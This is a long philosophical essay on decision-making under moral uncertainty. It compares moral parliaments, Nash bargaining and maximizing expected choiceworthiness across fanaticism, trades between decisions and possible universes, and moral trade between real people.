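Heiyau's doubt could also be factual. She may be sure that all suffering counts equally and unsure only whether insects suffer. The Nash formula averages over the facts first, so insects then fall under a single theory that counts all suffering, rather than a separate insect theory with one-in-a-million credence. The single theory's delegate works with the same expected numbers as before and wants to spend everything on insects. If Heiyau has 50% credence in that theory, up to half of her money may go to them.

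So how much influence insects get depends on whether she classes the question as moral or factual. In a parliament, higher stakes don't give a theory more seats, but each delegate can still use her influence to chase tiny probabilities of enormous value. Most delegates would be prone to this. The forum post *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* points out that many views besides total utilitarianism allow outcomes to be good without limit, including the view that only average welfare counts and some forms of egalitarianism. All of these views lead to fanatical choices when combined with expected value.

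### Unbounded, infinite and absolute values

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model requires the available options to have bounded values according to every theory. Total utilitarianism is an unbounded theory, since each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, but the model can still include it if the values of the options in the present decision stay within some limit. The model can't include it if one option is a gamble with infinite expected value, such as one that yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on.

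Infinite values are excluded altogether. They also cause trouble for MEC, as MacAskill and colleagues show with the case of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is worth 9.99, and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If we represent the prohibition as minus infinity, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is minus infinity, and MEC requires Doug to let the ten people die. But he should also have some credence in a view on which letting them die is absolutely wrong. Then both options have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, and MEC cannot rank them. Most real options have some chance of being infinitely right and some of being infinitely wrong, so their expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

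Jacob Ross suggested giving such theories zero or infinitesimally small credence. MacAskill and colleagues object that with zero credence, no evidence could ever change one's mind, even if all our intellectual peers came to accept absolutism after long reflection. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) considers a more refined arithmetic in which half of an infinite amount is less than the whole. MEC can then rank Doug's options again, but any theory with infinite stakes still outweighs every theory with finite ones.

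If Doug can only lie or not lie, the Nash solution doesn't need infinite values. The absolutist delegate wants the lowest possible probability of a lie, and a scale from 0 to 1 can represent that preference. With worst outcomes as the fallback, Doug lies with 99% probability. A finite scale fails when there is a third option, such as saving the ten without lying. The absolutist would rather do nothing than take a gamble that almost certainly saves the ten honestly but carries even a one-in-a-billion risk of a lie. No finite value for the wrongness of lying produces that refusal at every level of risk, so the model excludes the theory.

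MacAskill and colleagues propose two treatments for absolutism. One is to use only its ranking of the options and combine it with other theories by the Borda rule, which scores each option by how many others it beats. The other is to match the two theories' scales differently. We assumed that utilitarianism and absolutism agree on the value of a life. If they agree on the badness of a lie instead, absolutism counts lives only to break ties, and according to utilitarianism Doug's lie does 999 times as much good as a lie does harm. Doug should then lie as long as his credence in this version of utilitarianism is more than 1/999 of his credence in absolutism. (MacAskill and colleagues give 1/99, but the values they assign to the case imply 1/999.) The second treatment seems too convenient to me, since they find the original matching more plausible.

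Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say they don't know how to include theories that don't rank gambles by expected value, and that MEC has the same problem. Lloyd's bargaining rule is one way to include them.

### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that every way of handling tiny probabilities of enormous value has serious drawbacks. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with 99.9% probability. She agrees, and he offers a hundred years with 99.8%. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and she dies that night.

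A theory is reckless if it ranks the last ticket above the first. It prefers a tiny chance of a finite but good enough prize to any sure thing, however good. A theory is timid if it rejects one of the swaps because no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a slight drop in its probability. The only other possibility is to approve of every swap and still rank the last ticket below the first, which means giving up transitivity, the principle that an option better than a second one is also better than anything the second one beats.

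Timidity requires rejecting some apparent improvements, even though it sounds sensible. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we change the prize so that it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This is surely an improvement. Each further change of this kind multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller one by one. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory on which nothing could compensate for the drop from 10% to 9.9% has to reject at least one of these changes.

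A theory that is timid because it puts an upper limit on value has a second problem. How much good we do by helping people in extreme poverty could depend on how many wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, because these may have brought the universe close to the limit.

Recklessness is no easier to accept. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any guaranteed finite one. They also show that if an agent treats uncertainty about theories of value as expected utility theory treats uncertainty about facts, any credence in a reckless theory makes her reckless too. This holds even if she has 99% credence in a timid theory, because the possible loss on the timid theory is limited, while the prize on the reckless theory can grow until even 1% of it is larger.

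A moral parliament gives up transitivity. Suppose whether each ticket is worth anything depends on which moral theory is true. The first ticket has value according to every theory. Each later ticket is worth ten times as much as the one before it according to theories with 99.9% of the agent's credence in those on which the previous ticket has value, and nothing according to the rest. In a choice between neighbouring tickets, we can ignore the theories on which both are worthless. Of the remaining credence, 99.9% favours the swap, so the Nash solution, with worst outcomes as the fallback, makes the swap with 99.9% probability. If the devil offers the last ticket directly for the first, that probability is less than one in 10²¹. A parliament that simply voted would accept each of the 50,000 swaps but refuse the direct one. Newberry and Ord were willing to accept this inconsistency.

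### Is fanaticism a mistake?

MacAskill and colleagues argue that fanaticism is not a special objection to MEC, because it also arises from uncertainty about facts. Someone deciding whether to go to church should give some credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. Nobody has a fully satisfactory answer to such cases, but MacAskill and colleagues expect the best answer, whatever it is, to work for moral uncertainty too. They still reject Ross's suggestion that we simply accept fanaticism in cases like Doug's.

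Baker doubts that answers to fanaticism under factual uncertainty will also work for moral uncertainty. A common proposal for factual uncertainty is to limit how much anything can matter to the agent. But the agent can't put a limit on total utilitarianism without replacing it with a different theory. If she has any credence left in the original, MEC is still open to fanaticism.

Wilkinson (2020) goes further in *In defence of fanaticism*, arguing that we should accept fanaticism because a theory that avoids it must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in a lottery or let irrelevant background uncertainty affect how good a lottery is. Barrett argues against fanaticism in *In Defence of Moderation*, on the grounds that decision theory is supposed to tell us how to pursue our aims, and it seems wrong to pursue them by passing up a certain rescue for research that will almost certainly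 do nothing. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) suggests, in response to Beckstead and Thomas, that we may set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, as people have done for most of history.

I think the case for fanaticism about facts is stronger than its conclusion suggests, because each step in the devil's offer or the raffle is so hard to refuse. But the steps rely on a common unit, such as a year of life or a life saved. Moral theories may share no such unit, and then "ten times as good, with slightly less credence" has no meaning. Someone who rejects intertheoretic comparisons can therefore accept Wilkinson's conclusion about lotteries without having to donate to the Against Hell Foundation just because its stakes are so high.

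### Ignoring the extremes

Another approach keeps the common scale and limits the influence of extreme values. Szabo, Such and colleagues (*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, 2023) describe a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room. The left room is equally likely to hold four people or nobody. Utilitarianism, with 99% credence, favours the left room because the robot can expect to save two people there. A theory that imposes an absolute duty to save someone in plain danger, with 1% credence, favours the right room.

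| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Absolute duty (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot enters the right room. Szabo and colleagues call a method k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add theories with a total credence of at most k that dictate the ranking of the options. They prove that MEC is k-fanatical for every k above zero. The same is true of the rule that picks the option with the highest minimum score across theories.

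They propose two replacements. For each option, the k-trimmed mean removes the lowest scores, up to a total credence of k, does the same with the highest, and averages the rest. With k at 10%, the absolute duty drops out and the robot goes left. Theories with a total credence of k or less can no longer take over, but theories with slightly more still can. The second replacement is the credence-weighted median, which theories can't control in this way if together they have less than half the credence.

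The median has an obvious drawback, which Szabo and colleagues acknowledge. A theory with 51% credence always determines the outcome, however high the stakes are according to the other theories. They suggest that moderate trimming is probably the best compromise.

But trimming brings back the problem of how to count theories. Suppose a theory with 12% credence gives an option its lowest score. With k at 10%, the theory is too large to remove. If we describe it as two identical theories with 6% each, one drops out and half of the original theory's weight disappears. The Nash solution doesn't have this problem. With worst outcomes as the fallback, the robot enters the left room with 99% probability and the right room with 1%, however we divide the theories.

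Szabo and Modgil later used a similar framework in which a theory's credence varies with the context, so a theory can get less weight where it seems out of place. But if the framework then averages the theories' scores, as MEC does, any theory that keeps some credence can still dominate if its stakes are large enough.

Rescaling every theory's numbers to the same spread before applying MEC also prevents a takeover. Baker objects that this makes MEC insensitive to stakes, just as the Nash solution is.

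### Theories that are right about the stakes

Sometimes we want an unlikely theory to prevail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention someone nearly certain of consequentialism who can kill one person for a somewhat greater good. She hesitates because there is a small chance that killing is seriously wrong, which seems reasonable. If there are two options and the fallback is each theory's worst outcome, a prohibition in which she has 1% credence gets a 1% chance of stopping her under Nash bargaining. The parliament treats her much as it treats the donor in Lives or Souls, because the procedure does not distinguish sensible concerns from extravagant ones.

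A theory can still gain influence through evidence. Suppose Heiyau learns more about insects' nervous systems, and her credence in the view that their suffering counts rises from one in a million to one in ten. Under MEC, she was already giving them nearly everything, so she hardly changes what she does. In the moral marketplace, the insects' share rises from a millionth of her money to a tenth. This sensitivity to evidence counts in the parliament's favour, although it doesn't help the insects that suffer before she finds the evidence.

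The objection is most serious where the comparison of stakes is well founded. Two versions of utilitarianism that differ only over whether insects count assign the same badness to a human headache. This gives them a common unit, and the figure of a billion insects for every human then comes from counting, not from a delegate who made it up to get her way. The Nash solution does not use this information. Heiyau could use it by applying MEC within the utilitarian family and letting the family bargain as one party with theories that share no unit with it. If she has 50% credence in utilitarianism as a whole, the other theories would keep their half of her money, and the utilitarian half would go to insects.

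## Do deals across decisions and possible universes keep every theory's say?

A theory with few seats will lose most contested votes, but some of those votes may matter little to its delegate. She can concede them in return for support on issues that are serious under her theory. In Bostrom's example, the utilitarians win the donation by letting the egoists decide how the agent spends her evenings.

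Plant suggests a similar deal for the diner choosing between salad and factory-farmed meat. Suppose the theory that forbids the meat imposes a strict duty not to harm others but only a weak duty to help them, and her other theory is a form of utilitarianism. The delegates could agree that she orders the salad now and later does more charity work than she otherwise would. Plant compares the delegates to two friends, one who eats only at vegan restaurants and one who hardly minds where they eat but asks to choose the bar next time.

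### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She must either kill one person or let two others die, and she must give $1 million either to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in common-sense morality. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the value under total utilitarianism first, then under common-sense morality.

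| | Kill one person | Let two people die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to extinction prevention | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Total utilitarianism assigns 19 points to the choice of charity and 1 point to the choice between killing and letting die, while common-sense morality does the reverse.

If the delegates bargain over both choices at once, each can win the issue worth 19 points to her by conceding the issue worth 1. With worst outcomes as the fallback, the Nash solution is (9, 9), in which Jenny lets the two people die and gives the money to extinction prevention.

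If the delegates bargain over each choice separately, neither has anything to offer the other, and the Nash solution is a fair coin toss each time. Jenny is then equally likely to get any of the four combinations, including (−9, −9), in which she kills someone and gives the money to homeless people. The two tosses together have an expected value of 0 on each theory.

A minority theory gains even more from the joint bargain. Suppose Jenny has only 10% credence in common-sense morality. If the delegates bargain over each choice separately, each choice follows common-sense morality 10% of the time, and the result is worth −8 on common-sense morality and 8 on total utilitarianism. If they bargain over both choices at once, the solution is still (9, 9), as it is whenever her credence in each theory is at least 5%. The joint bargain adds 17 points for common-sense morality and 1 for total utilitarianism.

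But a trade like this works only if the two theories have different priorities. If the donation were also worth 19 points and the killing 1 on common-sense morality, its delegate could win the donation only by conceding the decision about the killing, which would matter far less to both sides. Her rival would refuse, and she would get just a tenth of what she could have had.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

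Jenny's credences and options are the same in both versions of the case, yet what she should do depends on whether she considers her choices together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. A small-world model includes only the decision at hand, while grander models include other decisions too. The grandest model, which includes everything the agent will ever decide, is the most fundamental, but nobody can use it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore think a practical method should give roughly the same answers in smaller models, however the agent divides up her decisions.

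MEC passes this test if the scale for comparing theories stays fixed and the theories treat the issues as separable. Suppose the numbers in Jenny's table are on a common scale. Killing the one person is better by 1 point on total utilitarianism and worse by 19 on common-sense morality. With equal credence in each theory, she therefore lets the two die, whether or not she also considers the donation.

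Plant replies that decisions are complicated in practice, but that this is no reason to reject bargaining in principle, since even someone with no moral doubts finds it hard to plan a life. In Plant's example, a student has 40% credence in a theory that favours work on existential risk and 60% in one that favours reducing poverty. If she considers her career alone, she should apparently spend 40% of it on AI safety research and the rest in international development, and she would probably do badly at both. If she considers her career and donations together, she can specialize. If her career and donations do equal amounts of good, she could work full-time in development and give 80% of her donations to AI safety, and each cause would get its proportional share of her efforts overall.

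The comparison with ordinary planning is limited, because a person who is certain of one moral theory loses nothing by taking separable choices one at a time. But if Jenny leaves the donation out of her model, she tosses a coin to decide whether to kill someone.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the agent's options are the plans she can now decide on, a view they call decisionism and base on work by Brian Hedden. Jenny can easily decide now about both the killing and the donation, so she should compare all four combinations, and she gets (9, 9). Without decisionism, their own theory would allow her to make the two choices separately and end up with any of the four, even (−9, −9). But she can't decide now on everything she will do for the rest of her life, unless she knows she is about to die. So her model should cover more than a single choice, but usually much less than a lifetime.

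This makes the boundary less arbitrary, but it also makes a theory's influence depend on what the agent foresees. If Jenny has to decide about the killing a day before she hears about the $1 million, the delegates can't trade the two issues. Common-sense morality then loses its protection, even though it is just as plausible as before.

She could prepare for this by resolving to give any money she ever receives to extinction prevention, in return for never killing anyone. Most people could decide on such a simple plan, even though it covers a whole lifetime. So decisionism may require people to make much broader bargains than Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest, as long as the terms are simple.

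Decisionism sets no limit for an agent who could plan her whole future in detail, so she would have to hold a single bargain over everything. Two agents with the same credences and opportunities might act differently because one is better at planning. This doesn't seem unfair in itself, since the better planner finds deals that every theory's delegate welcomes. But it means that decisionism spares us the difficulties of the grandest model only because we are poor planners.

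### One sitting or many?

Lloyd gives an example of what an agent misses by deciding one thing at a time. The agent has equal credence in two theories. She must spend 100 units of some resource now on D or E, and later she will get another 100 units to spend on E or F. The table shows the value of each unit.

| | D (available now) | E (available now and later) | F (available later) |
|---|---|---|---|
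| Theory 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Theory 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

If each delegate controls half of the resource in each period, the agent buys 50 units of D and 50 of E now, then 50 of E and 50 of F later. This is worth 750 on each theory. If the delegates can make a deal across the two periods, she spends everything on D now and everything on F later, which is worth 1,100 on each. An agent whose delegates bargain separately over each decision therefore passes up a plan that is better according to every theory she finds plausible.

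The delegates can avoid this loss without planning everything by making promises about the later choices they foresee. But the agent may not keep those promises. Suppose the delegates agreed that the agent would first buy 100 units of D, but she buys 50 units each of D and E. Lloyd holds that she should still spend the later 100 units on F. On this view, the delegate for theory 1 has already received what she bargained for, because the contract gave that delegate control over what the agent ought to do, and the agent ought to have bought more D.

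The actual result is worth 700 on theory 1 and 1,150 on theory 2. Although the delegate for theory 1 had control over what the agent ought to do, what the agent did left her worse off than no deal, which was worth 750 on her theory.

A single sitting that covered every decision would allow all the deals, but no human could hold one. Even someone who faces only twenty yes-or-no choices has more than a million combinations to compare. She has far more to compare if her later choices should depend on what she learns in the meantime. Her plan must also allow for changes in her moral views, which would change how many seats each theory has.

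If the agent holds many sittings, she misses deals that every delegate would welcome, but with only one, she can't work out what the delegates would agree to. She could settle for a rough bargain over the choices she expects to matter most, but how much a theory gets would then depend on which choices she includes.

### A bet on the size of the universe

Delegates who meet only once can also trade across possible facts. In a 2014 LessWrong post, Wei Dai argued that such trades could leave a theory with no influence in the universe we actually live in.

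Dai notes that people once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but that the best guess had since become about 10¹²⁰ operations. Dai imagines two people before this change. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares much more about the near future. They think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support only 10¹²⁰ operations and a 50% chance that it can support at least 3^^^3, a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion threes.

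Tom and Eve make a deal. If the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million. If it is huge, Eve will give Tom $100,000. At even odds, Eve expects to gain $450,000 and Tom expects to lose the same amount. But Tom wants to spend his money to make sure humanity's future goes well, and far more is at stake in a huge universe. If a dollar there does more than ten times as much good by his standards as a dollar in a small universe, he gains from the deal too.

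An agent unsure whether Tom's theory or Eve's is right has delegates for both, and the delegates could make the same deal with votes. Those who care most about what Dai calls astronomical waste (the loss of value when resources in space go unused) would trade their votes in a small universe for more votes in a huge one. If the universe turned out to be small, the other delegates would control everything the agent did, even though her credence in each theory hadn't changed.

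The Nash solution can produce an equally extreme deal. In an invented case, an agent has equal credence in total utilitarianism and egoism and thinks a small universe is as likely as a huge one. Influence over her choices is worth 1,000 times as much in a huge universe on total utilitarianism, but the same in both on egoism. On both theories, the value of influence is proportional to its amount. If the fallback is each theory's worst outcome, the utilitarian delegate gets complete control in a huge universe and none in a small one. The result would be the same if influence were worth only twice as much to utilitarianism in a huge universe.

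The more likely theory can also lose its say. If the agent has 99% credence in total utilitarianism and the ratio is 1,000, the egoist delegate still controls everything the agent does in a small universe. If each delegate instead falls back on her own share of the influence, with the agent's credences still as the exponents, the utilitarian delegate keeps about 88% of the control in a small universe. With the same fallback but 50% credence, the utilitarian delegate would keep none.

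The Nash formula's result doesn't depend on how one theory's stakes compare with another's. But the 1,000 in this case compares two possible universes by total utilitarianism's own standards, so it does affect the result. It leads the utilitarian delegate to trade away influence in one universe for more in the other.

### Does a deal that nobody made count?

Dai still seemed to care about astronomical waste in our universe, even when pretending to be certain that it could support no more than 10¹²⁰ operations. Dai's explanation was that either the parliament hadn't been in session before the facts were known, or its delegates hadn't been clever enough to make the deal. This leaves open whether an agent in this position should act as if the delegates had made the deal.

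Updateless decision theory seems to imply that she should. On this theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before she learned the facts. Dai knew of no specific argument against applying it here, but found the conclusion counterintuitive and thought the theory itself might be wrong. Nobody had fully worked out its mathematics or knew what it would recommend to humans. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai (2018) later accepted that a total utilitarian might reject the argument.

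One reply to the 2014 post was that a person might be unable to keep the egoist's side of the deal. If the universe were huge, she would have to make great sacrifices for the long-term future, and after a few years she might be too miserable to work well. The egoist delegate would then have nothing to offer in return, so the utilitarian delegate should keep her own votes in the small universe. This reply works against deals that demand a lifetime of sacrifice, but not against Tom and Eve's, because Eve can hand over $100,000.

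Another reply was that we don't need imaginary deals to explain why the size of the universe matters. Suppose a philanthropist plans to divide her money evenly between near-term and long-term causes. Long-term causes look more valuable if the universe is huge, so she should give them more if she learns that it is, and less if she learns that it is small. That seems sensible and leaves both theories some influence. But it requires her to weigh the stakes of different theories against each other, which MEC does and a moral parliament doesn't.

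The agent could also forbid the delegates to trade. Dai found the parliament less convincing after thinking through the example, but pointed out that a ban has a drawback. Without trades, the agent may choose one option when another is at least as good according to every theory and better according to some, as in Lloyd's example with D, E and F.

The bet may also be hard to settle. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* suggests that our universe might be a simulation inside a much larger one that our actions could affect, and treats this as another possible source of enormous value for a total utilitarian. If this is a real possibility, the agent can't be sure that she is in the small universe in which the utilitarian delegate gave up votes.

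### Cancelling deals after the facts are in

Lloyd uses an example to propose a general rule for deals that delegates make under uncertainty. An agent has equal credence in two theories and 100 units of a resource to spend now. There is a 20% chance that she will get another 100 units later, and spending those badly could do great damage according to one theory. That theory's delegate wants insurance against this, and the other delegate is willing to provide it.

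The insured delegate gives up control of her 50 units now. In return, if the later units arrive, the insurer gives her control of about 25 of the insurer's 50, so she controls about 75 in all. The contract raises the expected value from 0 to 35.7 on the insured delegate's theory and from 100 to 114.7 on the insurer's.

If the later units do arrive, Lloyd holds that the agent should follow the contract the delegates would have made if they had known this from the start, rather than the one they actually made. The insurer would then have demanded better terms, and the insured delegate would control only about 55 units. Lloyd argues that the agent shouldn't let the "dead hand" of her past evidence govern what she does now.

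Under this rule, Dai's problem largely disappears. In a small universe, the utilitarian delegate keeps her votes, because she would never have given them up if the delegates had known the universe was small. Similarly, the egoist delegate keeps hers in a huge universe. Neither delegate gives up any votes until the agent learns the universe's size, so the agent can cancel the deal without undoing anything she has already done.

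Cancelling an insurance contract is more complicated, because the insured delegate has already given up 50 units. If the later units never arrive, she gets nothing in return. If they do arrive, she gets control of about 5 extra units instead of the 25 in the contract. With Lloyd's numbers, the revised deal has an expected value of about −33 on her theory, compared with 0 without the deal, so she would refuse the contract if she knew how the agent would revise it.

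Lloyd avoids this refusal by stipulating that the delegates believe the agent will strictly enforce contracts about the future. The procedure works because the delegates are wrong about the rules, as with the hidden count. A delegate who knew the actual rules would accept only deals that didn't require her to concede something first.

### A say on average and a say in fact

A deal across decisions can give every theory something in the actual world. Jenny both gives the money to extinction prevention and refrains from killing. Under a deal across possible universes, each side gets its reward in a different universe, only one of which is the agent's own.

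The Nash solution guarantees each theory at least its credence times the largest gain it could have had, but only on average over the possible facts. In the invented case with equal credences and a ratio of 1,000, total utilitarianism gets 1,000 of a possible 1,001 points when worst outcomes are the fallback, almost twice its guaranteed minimum of 500.5. All of those points come from the possibility that the universe is huge, so if the universe is small, the utilitarian delegate has no influence over what the agent does.

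Protecting a theory before the agent learns the facts therefore doesn't guarantee its protection afterwards. To guarantee that too, the agent could reserve some votes for each theory in every possible universe and forbid the delegates to trade them. But the delegates would object. The utilitarian values a tenth of the influence in the small universe only as much as a ten-thousandth of the influence in the huge one, so she would gladly trade it for anything more.

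## Does a seat in the parliament protect a rival value system in the world?

Reserving votes would protect a theory from its own delegate's bargains, but the agent would still decide which theories had any votes. She assigns seats according to her own credences, and the people who hold a value system have no say in this, however many of them there are.

### Who appoints the delegate?

In the Nash formula, a theory with zero credence has an exponent of 0. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so the theory has no effect on which option wins.

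*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes Paul, who gives 10% of his income to charities that fight poverty. He enjoys many vegetarian dishes but usually eats meat, because it is a bit more convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. If he is certain of this, animals have no delegate in his parliament and he keeps eating meat. But his friend Victoria, a vegetarian, offers to start giving 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops. He accepts because he wants more money to go to fighting poverty, though he is still as sure as ever that animals don't matter.

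Animals and people who haven't been born yet have nothing to offer Paul themselves, so a parliament can do more for them than trade can. If Paul had 10% credence that animals matter, animals would have a delegate in his parliament even if he had never met Victoria.

The holders of a value system cannot choose or dismiss its delegate. The agent imagines the delegate from her own understanding of the theory, which may be wrong. If she thinks a religion's burial rules express a mild preference, when its followers consider them sacred, the delegate will trade the rules away for a small concession that the followers would have refused. Victoria, by contrast, judges for herself whether her deal with Paul is good for animals, and either of them can end it at any time.

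A seat for one group can even endanger another. Suppose the agent has 10% credence in a religion that wants to eliminate a rival faith, and no credence in the rival. The first religion's delegate may spend a tenth of the agent's money on persecution, and the other delegates may not care enough to offer her a deal to stop. Ord acknowledges a similar risk in trade between real people, because a deal only has to be better in the view of those who make it. But the followers of a real faith can make a counter-offer or defend themselves.

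### A tenth of the money or a one-in-ten chance of all of it

An agent may have some credence in a minority value system and still leave the people who hold it with nothing. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's case Splitting the Pot, James has a fixed sum to give away and can fund work on poverty or on animal welfare. He doesn't know which does more good per dollar because he is unsure how the two kinds of good compare.

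Suppose James has 90% credence in a theory on which only the poverty work has value and 10% in one on which only the animal work does. Both theories are linear, so each further dollar is worth as much as the last. With worst outcomes as the fallback, the Nash solution allows James either to give a tenth of the money to animal welfare or to hold a lottery in which animal welfare has a 10% chance of getting everything. The Nash product is about 0.72 either way. But the split guarantees the animal charities a tenth of the money, while the lottery has a 90% chance of leaving them with nothing.

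The lottery seems less worrying if many people hold one. If 1,000 donors like James gave equal sums and each held a separate draw, animal welfare would almost certainly get between 7% and 13% of the total. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention this defence of randomizing but set it aside, because they want to work out what one uncertain person should do before asking what happens if everyone does it. The defence fails if one person controls most of the money, since a single draw then decides where most of it goes.

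James's two options are equally good for a minority theory only if its values are linear. The table shows each option's value to a theory with 10% credence, on a scale where having all the money is worth 1.

| How the theory values money | A certain tenth | A 10% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: value equals the share it gets | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Diminishing: value is the square root of the share | 0.32 | 0.1 |
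| Satiable: 1% of the money is enough | 1 | 0.1 |
| Increasing: value is the square of the share | 0.01 | 0.1 |

In the last row, each further dollar is worth more than the one before, so the theory has a convex utility function. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a forum discussion, describes agents with such functions as risk-seeking: for a given expected amount of resources, they prefer a gamble between all and nothing. The Nash solution would then strictly favour the lottery, and the minority theory's delegate would ask for it.

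### Values that need only a little

Satiable values can be almost fully met with a limited amount of resources. Suppose that, under the theory with 10% credence, the only thing that matters is ending one cruel farming practice, and that ending it would cost 1% of James's money. Under that theory, each dollar is worth as much as the last until the practice ends, after which more money is worth nothing.

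If both theories get zero when bargaining fails, the Nash solution gives this theory exactly 1% of the money, which satisfies it fully, and leaves the poverty theory 99%. The Nash product is 0.99, against 0.72 for the lottery, so the certain share now ranks strictly higher. The formula would give a linear theory a share equal to its credence, so this theory would be fully satisfied even if James's credence in it were 1% rather than 10%.

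Suppose instead that each theory keeps its own share of the money if bargaining fails. The farming theory then starts with 10%, ten times what it needs, and no deal can improve its position. Because its gain is always 0, the product of the gains is 0 for every deal, and the formula has no unique solution. Both delegates would accept any split that leaves the farming theory with between 1% and 10%, and any such split fully meets its aims. James could add a rule against waste and put the spare 9% into poverty work.

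*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to the distant future. It argues that a small fraction of all resources could bring about a nearly ideal future according to many satiable views, and that we should aim to do this. How much this would achieve depends on how value compares across moral theories. A nearly ideal world on a modest view might matter as much as one on a view whose ideal requires whole galaxies, or it might matter far less.

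### Trade between real people

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. They agree to give the money to Oxfam instead, because both think Oxfam does some good and their original gifts would largely have cancelled out.

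The two planned donations don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 and still give $9,000 to gun control. The deal can also work when the two donors disagree about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two original gifts as equivalent to giving $500 to their own side. They should still prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

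Here the fallback is what Rebecca and Christopher would do without a deal, so nobody has to choose one. Real people can also often avoid gambling. In another of Ord's cases, two people would achieve much more on a Sunday afternoon by working on the same project, but each slightly prefers working alone on their own project to joining the other's. They could toss a coin to choose the project. Or they could work on one person's project, and that person could redirect some of their charitable donations to the other's favourite cause. With the values Ord assumes, this deal is better for both than any lottery. If they expect to face the same choice every week, they can take turns.

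But real people face a problem of trust that imaginary delegates don't. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. They could check on each other, or put money in escrow and forfeit it if they cheat. It is harder for Victoria to know whether Paul would have become a vegetarian anyway, and even Paul may not know. Ord also warns that someone might start eating meat hoping others will pay him to stop.

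Markets for moral trade have had a mixed record. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites matched voters in different states who wanted to swap votes. Some closed for fear of prosecution, although a federal appeals court later ruled in favour of vote swapping. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send both to charity. It closed before any trades took place, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law.

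These deals protect a minority value system only if its holders have something to offer. Victoria's income gives her influence over Paul. A vegetarian with no money to spare would have to rely on persuading him.

### A seat for every person

We could allocate seats by headcount to give people without wealth a say. John proposes something like this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that humans do. Under "deep democracy", which John calls "a real life moral parliament", developers would align AGI with a process that responds to every person's entire set of values. Decisions would depend on how many people care about something and how strongly, so a 51% majority couldn't simply get its way. Even very unusual values would have some place in the future.

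How well this hedges against moral error depends on how many people hold the correct theory. If one person in a million holds it, it gets a millionth of the seats, however strong the arguments for it are. An agent's own parliament could give it more seats, but only if she found those arguments convincing.

A commenter on John's essay asked how the process would work if 1% of people cared about the suffering of wild animals, 49% wanted to spread nature and 50% didn't care about either. The reply in the comments was Nash bargaining with equal weight for every person. If the two groups want exactly opposite things, the minority gets very little. If we leave out the people who don't care and use each group's worst outcome as the fallback, Nash bargaining maximizes x^49 × (1 − x), where x is how far nature spreads as a share of the maximum. This gives x = 98%. But the groups might find a compromise,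 such as spreading plants without animals that can suffer, or looking after the animals' welfare as nature spreads.

Another commenter found the proposal underspecified. Any actual system has to sacrifice some values to others, so it is harder to favour than the general idea of a process that responds to everyone's values. This commenter also doubted that an individual with her own AI would choose such a process, because whatever other people do, she gets more of what she wants if her AI pursues her values than if it pursues a mixture of everyone's. The reply is that most people would still do better under a shared process than in a fight for control, so they have reason to band together and demand one.

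The same commenter suggested that trade already takes account of people's values in fine detail, without any central authority. The rich have far more influence in a market, but governments could correct this by redistributing wealth. People would then own resources and wouldn't need seats. This is like the moral marketplace with real owners. In both, someone has to decide who gets an initial share.

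### When both sides want everything

Trade works well if people want different things. Forethought imagines a future in which most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a small group wants the greatest possible total welfare. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. Both groups would then get nearly everything they want.

The gains are much smaller if both groups have linear values and don't care where or when they get their resources. Each group probably has a particular idea of the best use of a galaxy, and any compromise may be worth little to either. They might do no better than dividing the galaxies between them. Forethought adds that similar values can make trade harder. Two people who both care about worship but follow different gods have little to exchange, since nobody can worship both at once, and either could more easily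 make a deal with an environmentalist.

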